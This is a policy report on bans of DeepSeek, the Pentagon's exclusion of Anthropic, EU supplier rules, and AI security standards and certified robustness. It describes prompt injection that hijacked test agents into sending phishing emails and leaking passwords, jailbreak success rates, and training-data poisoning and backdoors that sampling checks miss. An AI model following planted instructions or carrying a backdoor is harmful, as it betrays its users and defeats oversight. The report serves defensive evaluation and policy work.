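
### Restrictions on DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and governments began restricting its products within two weeks.

| Government | When | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | Privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Texas | January 2025 | No DeepSeek app on state government devices |
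| Australia | February 2025 | Federal agencies had to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices |
| South Korea | February 2025 | No new downloads of the app, until late April |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | No DeepSeek products in public administration |
| United States | December 2025 | Congress told the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems |

Italy and South Korea restricted DeepSeek's app under privacy law, and South Korea's regulator let it return after DeepSeek changed how it handled data. Most of the other restrictions are based on DeepSeek's country of origin, so the company can't get them lifted by making similar changes.

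Many of these measures target DeepSeek's own app, which is the easiest product to justify excluding. DeepSeek's privacy policy says that it stores users' data in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. If a doctor pastes a referral letter into the app, the patient's details leave the country. DeepSeek also left a database open to the internet, which the security firm Wiz found in January 2025. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats, though a start-up anywhere could make that mistake.

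DeepSeek also publishes its weights, which can't send anything to China by themselves. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that the company didn't let employees use the DeepSeek app, while Microsoft was offering R1 to customers on its own cloud. These positions are consistent because the risks depend on who runs the model.

| Risk | DeepSeek's app | Weights on an American cloud | Weights on the hospital's servers |
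|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data goes to China | Yes | No, unless the cloud company sends it there | No |
| An outsider can change the model unnoticed | Yes, DeepSeek | Yes, the cloud company | Only by breaking in |
| The model follows malicious instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The weights contain a backdoor | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### What the American tests found

The best-known evidence on how DeepSeek's models behave comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, as Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* summarises. CAISI built AI agents on the models and planted instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. NIST reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely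 to follow these instructions than agents based on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and leaked passwords, according to CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. DeepSeek's models also complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

A twelvefold difference matters to a hospital that wants an agent to read letters from strangers. Suppose, for illustration, that an American model follows 1% of planted instructions and DeepSeek's follows 12%. Over 20 independent attempts, an attacker would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once against the American model and a 92% chance against DeepSeek's.

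However, the tests are more than a year old, and NIST itself warns that evaluations have to adapt to new attacks. American models also differ widely from one another. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. That test was different from CAISI's, so the ratios aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who checked only whether a model was American would have missed this difference.

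CAISI's hijacking results show a weakness that any attacker can use, including one with no connection to China, so they are not evidence of a backdoor. In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that 19% of the code its researchers asked R1 to write had serious flaws. The figure rose to 27% when they said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Even so, the model's origin had affected its security in a way that few buyers would think to test.

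Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the US Commerce Secretary called reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted". But according to Digital Watch, downloads of the company's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, so restrictions on government use seem to have done little to reduce private demand.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

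In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used supply chain powers against Anthropic, an American developer. The department had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

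Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

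Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal letters of 4 March were narrower. They invoked Section 3252 and a 2018 law, Section 4713, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains. The department then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

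Civilian agencies had already acted on the president's announcement. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude on 3 March. A veterans' hospital that relied on Claude could have suddenly lost it because of a dispute about weapons and surveillance.

#### Each side's case

The department set out its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that Anthropic wanted a say in operational decisions, that it had criticised the department in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

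Anthropic replied that once the department was running a model, the company couldn't alter it, switch it off or see what users typed. It added that the department and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. Anthropic had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to secretly alter a future version.

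That fear has some basis, because a developer could hide a change in a new version and acceptance tests would probably miss it. But the same is true of every supplier of models whose workings the buyer can't interpret. If the department considers this risk unacceptable, it needs better ways to check all these suppliers.

#### Two laws and two rulings

Because the department had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

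| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it covers | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance | 30 days to respond, which the agency can postpone if the need is urgent |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
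| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Nothing in the record showed that the department had considered milder measures. She noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

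The Washington court was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By early June the department had reaffirmed its decision (MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covered, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

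The wording of the laws may explain part of the difference, since an American company fits the term "any person" more easily than "an adversary". But the two courts also disagreed about the Constitution. The Washington majority found that Hegseth had broken no constitutional limit.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it reverses this ruling too, the Section 4713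 exclusion stands and Claude stays out of the department's systems. Civilian agencies can buy Claude again, at the discount GSA negotiated in October.

#### Misuse of a security power or a buyer's choice

Supporters of the exclusion see the government as a customer insisting on a product it can depend on. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential military AI keeping control over its lawful uses, because commanders would then not know what they could rely on. A hospital would have a similar complaint if the maker of its chatbot could decide which patients the chatbot would help.

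Critics reply that Congress wrote these laws for a different danger. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the Washington majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's words point to other threats. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the department chose a rarely used security law when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing.

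Both sides agree that the department may stop buying Claude, and Judge Lin said so explicitly. They disagree about whether it may do so through a security finding, which affects other people much more than ending a contract does. When a contract ends, the supplier loses one customer. After the designation, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it, and Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. One partner switched to a competitor's model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

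Thayer's argument is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, and perhaps to keep Claude out of the products it depends on from contractors, but a weaker reason to call the company a saboteur. The designation may also make buyers less safe if it makes suppliers afraid to tell a powerful customer what their models can't do reliably.

### The European Union's proposal on high-risk suppliers

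The European Union has been trying to write general rules for excluding suppliers. *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) traces these rules to the EU's 2020 toolbox for 5G security. The toolbox was voluntary, and by June 2023 only 10 of the 27 member countries had used it to restrict high-risk suppliers such as Huawei.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to make such restrictions binding in a revised Cybersecurity Act, often called CSA2. The proposal covers 18 critical sectors, including health, energy and transport. The Commission could designate a foreign country as a source of cybersecurity risk, treat suppliers with ties to that country as high-risk, and exclude them from essential infrastructure. Mobile phone networks would have 36 months to remove these suppliers' important components once the Commission published its list of high-risk suppliers.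 The proposal isn't specifically about AI, so a hospital using a Chinese model would probably be affected only if officials decided the model was a critical component.

Member governments have reportedly removed the power to designate countries. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026), citing Politico, attributes this to fear of economic retaliation from Beijing. Regulators could still ban or remove individual companies' dangerous equipment, and Huawei remains exposed to restrictions (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). The proposal is not yet law, and the governments must still agree on a final text with the European Parliament. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the Parliament, has criticised the change, arguing that Europe loses influence if it won't name its adversaries.

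Judging companies one at a time is fairer to a careful Chinese firm, but it works poorly for open models. A regulator can blacklist DeepSeek, but anyone can republish its weights under another name, whereas telecoms equipment is much harder to disguise.

### Exclusion by origin or by tested properties

Excluding a supplier by origin is faster than testing its product. Australia acted 15 days after DeepSeek released R1, whereas CAISI published its test results more than eight months after the release. For a hosted service, more testing would hardly have changed the decision, because patients' data would go to China however well the model performed. Origin also matters for any product that a supplier can update remotely, since a government could compel the supplier to send a harmful update after the product had passed every test.

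When a hospital runs a model's weights itself, test results are usually more informative than the developer's nationality. A health ministry could require any model that reads outside documents and controls tools to resist a set proportion of hijacking attempts. DeepSeek's 2025 models would probably fail, and some American ones might too. The ministry could still let hospitals use models that fail for summaries, where a hijacked model can do less damage. The requirement would also give DeepSeek a reason to build a more secure model, which a ban based on nationality would not.

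No detector reliably finds backdoors, so tests are least useful against a patient intelligence service. A hostile government's power over a developer is therefore some of the best evidence of risk, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the model. That seems a good enough reason to keep the developer's models out of weapons and power-grid controls, where an undetected backdoor would be disastrous. It is a much weaker reason to ban them from a hospital's appointment system.

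A model's origin is also harder to establish than a phone mast's. DeepSeek trained one of its published models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama, an American model, on answers from its own R1 model. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove Chinese censorship. Anyone writing a rule against "Chinese models" would need to decide whether it covers each of these. GSA had a similar difficulty when it tried to ban foreign components, and ended up asking who controls the company.

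Other countries can apply origin tests too. After the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, a European hospital could reasonably have treated American origin as a risk to its service. As the EU's retreat shows, a country can also retaliate against governments that single it out. A published test that every supplier has to pass is easier to defend as neutral, although Beijing might still retaliate if only Chinese companies failed it.

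A broad ban also removes useful products. Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open models. If a hospital could no longer run one on its own servers and found no adequate substitute, it might switch to an American model hosted in the cloud, which would mean sending patient notes to an outside company. The ban would also leave buyers with fewer suppliers in a market that a handful already dominate.

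Replacement costs depend largely on what the government excludes. When the United States made small phone companies remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, Congress set aside $1.9 billion in 2020 and had to add about $3 billion in 2024. Switching from one rented model to another costs far less, but a hospital that has fine-tuned its own model would have to repeat that work and test the result. Governments could prevent much of this cost by publishing their criteria before hospitals buy. When they exclude a product already in use, they could set the deadline according to the danger. They could immediately cut off an app that leaks patient data, but allow months to replace a model on an isolated server.

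## Security standards and certification for AI systems

A test that every supplier must pass needs published requirements and someone to check products against them. The European Union has used such a system for decades for products such as toys, lifts and pacemakers, and is now extending it to AI. As of December 2026, companies can get a certificate for how they manage AI, but the main European standard for the security of high-risk AI systems is still a draft.

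### From law to certificate

European product laws usually set general goals. The AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. The European Commission then asks three standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to turn these goals into checkable requirements. Their committees consist largely of industry experts. If the Commission accepts a standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it "harmonised". A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it has met the matching part of the law unless evidence shows otherwise. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way.

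The next step is conformity assessment. Suppose the hospital wants its chatbot to rank emergency patients by urgency. Software that guides treatment normally counts as a medical device that an outside company, called a notified body, must assess. A national authority checks the notified body's competence and supervises it. If the chatbot passes, the notified body issues a certificate, and the seller signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

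For most stand-alone uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, the supplier assesses its own system. A supplier of AI that keeps a water supply safe, for example, would sign its own declaration, with no certificate from an outside body. The CE mark looks the same whether or not a notified body (an independent assessor) was involved, except that a four-digit number follows it if one was. A buyer who doesn't know this could easily mistake a supplier's self-assessment for an independent one.

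Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that sellers of high-risk systems must keep a plan for monitoring them in use, and that the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. National authorities can demand documents, test products and order them off the market. A seller that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

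### What EN 304 223 requires

The most complete European standard on AI security so far is EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It covers systems that use deep neural networks, including language models, unless they exist only for research. Its 13 principles span a system's life cycle from design to disposal.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
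| Design | Train staff about AI threats; design for security; assess threats and manage risks; keep people responsible |
| Development | Track assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test |
| Deployment | Inform users and support them during incidents |
| Maintenance | Provide updates; monitor behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models securely |

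These principles contain 72 provisions, most of which name who must act: developers, the "system operators" who deploy a model, or the "data custodians" who control its data. A company has to do whatever a provision says it "shall" do, but "should" is only a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should". Using independent security testers, analysing logs for signs of poisoning and retesting after a major update are all recommendations, so a company could conform without doing any of them.

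Three of the compulsory provisions show what an assessment might involve. The first limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs, and requires somebody to assess the risk of granting them. The second requires developers who train on public data to document where it came from, how they got it and how they used it, because, according to ETSI, people tend to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The third requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use, so the chatbot's seller couldn't rely on the model developer's scores alone.

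| Requirement | Evidence an assessor could ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | A list of every account and token the system uses, and an attempt to exceed their powers | A token with an administrator's powers |
| Records of public training data | A log of web addresses and download times, which the assessor searches for a page of her choice | The log names only large collections |
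| Rerun evaluations | The seller's own dated results for the version it runs | A copy of the developer's published scores |

LiteLLM would have failed the first check in October because its agents' token carried all the powers of the organisation's owner. The second check would have helped the hospital whose supplier trained on a poisoned dataset. However, ETSI recommends but doesn't require recording each page's address and download time, and a developer with vaguer records couldn't easily tell whether its training set included a known bad page.

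#### The British origin of the standard

Britain's science ministry and the NCSC wrote the text on which ETSI based its standard for securing AI. The British government, by then outside the EU, published the text as a voluntary code of practice in early 2025, and ETSI issued a technical specification that April. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) pointed out that the specification's 13 principles and five phases were identical to the British ones, which ETSI had not mentioned. ETSI then acknowledged the British source. The specification became a full European standard in December, and countries had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it.

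Britain had already done this with its 2018 code for connected devices such as cameras and baby monitors, which also had 13 points and became an ETSI standard in 2020. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* describes a separate, later specification for testing products against that standard. In April 2024 Britain made three of the 13 points compulsory, including a ban on easily guessed default passwords. ETSI has a similar assessment document for the AI standard, TS 104 216. If AI follows the same path at the same speed, Britain might turn a few of the provisions into law around 2030.

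EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but not all European Standards are harmonised. The Commission has not cited EN 304 223 under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

### The AI Act and its unfinished standard

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Sellers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, which the European Commission's *Article 15* summarises as data and model poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality. The article covers inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, though it doesn't name prompt injection, which researchers first described in 2022, a year after the Commission proposed the law.

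These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due to start. National Law Review reports that stand-alone systems on the high-risk list, including those for critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on sale by their deadline are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives sellers a reason to launch early and put off redesigns.

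The missing standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was ready. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, which covers quality management. A seller that follows it can show orderly procedures but would still have to prove separately that its product resists attack. Meanwhile, sellers can use guides such as the *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, though that guideline has no legal force.

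The standard for Article 15's security requirements will be EN 18282. A draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was open for public comment from May to July 2026. It asks sellers to examine the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then to address measures, tests and documentation. Testers must state what they assumed an attacker knew, which matters because many published defences failed once attackers could adapt to them. The draft also lists events in a system's life that trigger testing.

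The draft covers only attacks specific to AI and leaves ordinary software security to other standards, although malicious packages have done most of the known damage. The hospital's chatbot could pass every test in the draft while running a compromised copy of LiteLLM. The draft also gives detailed measures for each of poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, but covers threats specific to generative AI in a single clause of about a page. That seems too little for the systems most exposed to prompt injection. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a seller can use an alternative and justify it in its documents. This is sensible in a field that changes so fast, but it will make assessments harder to compare.

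To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard can skip its final vote if the public enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then not considered until the next edition. They call the measure exceptional and temporary, but a critic could find a real gap in EN 18282 and the standard could still be published unchanged. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in the process. Openness matters because companies that will have to follow a standard can help write it, and no parliament considers the requirements they drop in committee.

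Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems without fixing their excessive requirements. The delay has some value because sellers would otherwise have faced security duties without a standard explaining them. But a rule that isn't in force doesn't protect patients, and the delay will have achieved little if the standards miss their next deadline too.

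The language model that the hospital's seller rents comes under different rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to protect the models and the computers they run on. The Commission has not asked for harmonised standards for these models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't bring a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

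### Product duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers much of the ordinary security that EN 18282 leaves out. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems. Manufacturers will have to ship products without known exploitable flaws, provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and take due care with components from others, including open-source ones. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also tell whoever maintains it. (Duties to report attacks started earlier, in September 2026.)

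The Act applies to products and to the cloud functions those products depend on, such as the service that stores a connected camera's recordings. If the chatbot is an app that the hospital installs, the Act covers the app and the servers it depends on. A chatbot that patients use only through a website may fall outside the Act, even if it runs the same code. Medical devices are exempt because they have their own law, so the version that ranks emergency patients would also be exempt.

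Some products fall under both Acts. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary protection. The seller normally goes through only one assessment, under the AI Act, which avoids duplicate paperwork. But the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements are general, and only its preamble mentions data poisoning. A seller might document its patching in detail and cover poisoning in a paragraph, so authorities will need to check carefully what the declaration says about poisoning.

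Here, too, the standards lag behind the duties they support. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard, which sets out general principles, appeared on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 standards are in development. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ETSI began its approval process for 17 others in August.

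### ISO, NIST and Chinese standards

Certificates can cover products, services, processes, management systems or organisations, according to *Artificial intelligence conformity assessment* from BSI, the British standards body. The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for management systems. The standard requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, choose controls and keep improving. An accredited certifier examines the documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

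When a hospital buys a chatbot, the seller's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can show that someone at the seller is responsible for AI risks and reviews them, but not that the chatbot is secure. The seller could give the chatbot far too much access and keep its certificate, as long as it had recorded the risk, followed its own procedure and accepted the result.

This problem has occurred in medicine. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, even though a German notified body had approved its quality system and visited repeatedly. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to examine the devices themselves, but had to act on evidence of a problem.

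American standards work tends towards voluntary guidance. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The profile helps organisations decide what to do first without prescribing how to do it. NIST's planned control overlays are more specific, adapting the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies already have to use. A 2025 concept paper proposed separate overlays for five situations, including fine-tuning a model and using a team of AI agents. The overlays could have more practical effect than the profile because agencies can write individual controls into contracts.

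China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary but close to compulsory, because companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who use the standard to judge them. It uses "security" much more broadly than European standards do, and many of the risks it lists concern a model's output, including political content.

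The Chinese approach has the advantage of exact numbers. Under the 2024 technical document behind the standard, companies were to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen training items by hand, and at least 96% had to be acceptable. This check works well for catching widespread bad content but is nearly useless against a backdoor. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the 250 malicious documents made up 0.00016% of the text. If all items were the same length, a sample of 4,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Even if it did include one, the dataset would pass, because the threshold allows 160 bad items.

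| Document | What it covers | Legal force in December 2026 | Certificate available |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Security of AI systems | Voluntary | No official EU scheme, though private assessors can use it |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not yet |
| EN 18286 | Providers' quality management | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity | For management only |
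| Cyber Resilience Act | Software and connected devices | Main duties apply from December 2027 | Hardly, as most of its standards are unfinished |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Voluntary | Yes |
| NIST profile and overlays | Security priorities and controls | Voluntary for companies | No |
| GB/T 45654 | Public generative AI services in China | Voluntary in form, close to compulsory in practice | Government registration |

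### When a certified system changes

An assessor examines a system as it is on a particular day. A company that updates its chatbot every two weeks will release 26 versions between annual audits.

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the seller didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Changes that the seller described in advance are exempt. For example, the seller of an appointment chatbot could declare that it will fine-tune the chatbot every month on new calls and keep its accuracy above a set level. This exemption is practical because a full assessment every month would be too expensive. But if an annotation contractor poisoned one month's calls, the planned update would install a backdoor that accuracy tests wouldn't reveal, and the approval would remain valid.

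Adding tools is a more common change and probably a more dangerous one. The hospital's IT department might connect the chatbot to email in an afternoon without changing the model, which would give the chatbot the last of the three abilities Willison warned about. EN 304 223 deals with this fairly well because it requires a new threat assessment whenever somebody adds or changes a setting. Under the AI Act, a hospital that gave an ordinary chatbot a high-risk purpose would take on the provider's duties. The original seller would not have to help if it had expressly ruled out high-risk use.

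An AI system can change without the certificate holder doing anything, because the developer may replace the rented model or a connector's author may rewrite a tool's description. One response is to keep checking the system after it is certified. According to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026), ETSI published a framework in January 2026 for the ongoing assessment of AI systems that change over time. Automated checks could test daily whether the chatbot's permissions have grown or its resistance to planted instructions has fallen. They would catch only the changes that somebody had thought to measure. The assessor would also need continuing access to a system that handles patient records, which adds a supplier to the chain.

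A simpler improvement would be for each certificate to list the model version, connected tools and permissions it covers, and to lapse when any of them changes outside agreed limits. The hospital could then compare the certificate with the chatbot it is running. For a hosted model, the hospital would still be relying on the developer to report the version accurately.

### Mathematical guarantees

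Computer scientists use "certified" much more strictly, to mean there is a proof that no attack of a given kind and size can change a model's answer. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, whose standard form Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019.

Take a program that recognises road signs. A computer stores a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. The method adds random noise to all of them, asks the model what it sees, and repeats this thousands of times. The answer is whichever sign the model names most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer and *p*B the share that get the runner-up. No attack smaller than the following radius can change the answer:

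R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes it makes to the numbers. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. An attack of size *r* moves the cloud of noisy copies by *r*/σ standard deviations. At worst, that lowers the winner's score on the bell curve by *r*/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The two scores start 2.56 apart, so they meet when each has moved 1.28, which happens at *r* = 0.64. Both answers then have a 50% share. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works or how the attacker searches for a weakness, so it holds against cleverer attackers too.

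The guarantee is narrow, though. An attacker who spread a change of size 0.64 evenly over the whole picture could alter each number by only 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. A sticker that covered 50 by 50 pixels and changed each number there by 0.5 would have a size of about 43, nearly 70 times the radius. The guarantee therefore does not cover the marked stop signs that worried Comiter. It also proves only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If someone poisoned the model to read stop signs as speed limits, randomized smoothing could certify the wrong answer. Because the shares are estimated from a sample, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong.

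Later work has improved the results and extended the idea to other attacks. Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of pictures in a standard test against attacks of size 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised that to 71% in 2022 by first cleaning up the noisy pictures with an image-generating model. For text, Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 systematically deleting parts of a prompt and checking each shortened version with a safety filter. This gives a guarantee against attackers who disguise a harmful request by adding a limited number of tokens.

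Levine and Feizi extended the idea to poisoned training data in 2020. Their method splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote. One poisoned example can affect only one model, so at worst it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. If the winner leads by 21 votes, ten poisoned examples can't change the result. Guaranteeing a language model's answer against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would require a lead of more than 500 votes. Even if all the models agreed, a developer would need at least 501 of them, each trained on only about a five-hundredth of the data.

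Debenedetti and colleagues offer what is probably the most useful guarantee at present for a hospital's chatbot, because it limits what an agent does rather than what a model answers. An assessor could check its policy in plain language, for example that patient records go only to addresses the hospital has approved. A process standard such as EN 304 223 covers far more, from staff training to disposal, but following it doesn't prove that any particular attack will fail.

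### Proposals for better standards and audits

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to decide what the field should do next. Fourteen of them scored the options at a workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each would be. Technical standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance, but neither made the top ten on the other measure. The experts apparently thought audits more important than standards but harder to achieve. With so few people scoring, a difference of a place or two means very little.

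The agenda's main proposal on standards is a grid of protective measures, such as isolation, supervision and redundancy, against parts of an AI system, such as hardware, networks, models and data. Each cell would say whether a measure applies. Duplicate hardware might make sense only for critical infrastructure, for instance, while isolating software components should apply almost everywhere. Gekker and colleagues also want standards for

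- an agent's working memory, including how quickly a monitor must notice an attack spread over several messages
- training, with proof that nobody tampered with data or weights and almost no loss of speed
- model weights, spelling out what each of several security levels requires in practice.

They want requirements that an auditor can measure, such as how fast a monitor detects an intruder and how often it raises false alarms. A rule that only tells a company to protect its weights adequately would not qualify, and neither would Article 15's "appropriate level". Specifications for expert red-teaming, in which hired attackers test a system, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. These could help the hospital directly, because a seller's claim to have "red-teamed" its chatbot can currently mean almost anything.

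Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of them own part of it. The paper discloses this and says that independent reviewers checked for bias. The proposals still seem sound, but companies that sell audits are probably not the best judges of how many are needed.

### The box-ticking objection

Critics of certification say that companies learn to satisfy the assessor instead of stopping attackers. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* shows how this could happen. One item on its list of yes-or-no evidence is whether a company has completed and recorded its robustness test reports, so a company could truthfully answer yes even if its results were poor.

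The AI Act's wording and procedures add to the problem. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the Act's security provisions and a gap between its legal terms and what machine-learning researchers measure. Jacobs and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, object that the Act borrows procedures from older product laws and so sorts systems by risk without properly considering the risks specific to AI. A notified body with decades of experience checking pacemakers may have no staff who can test for prompt injection.

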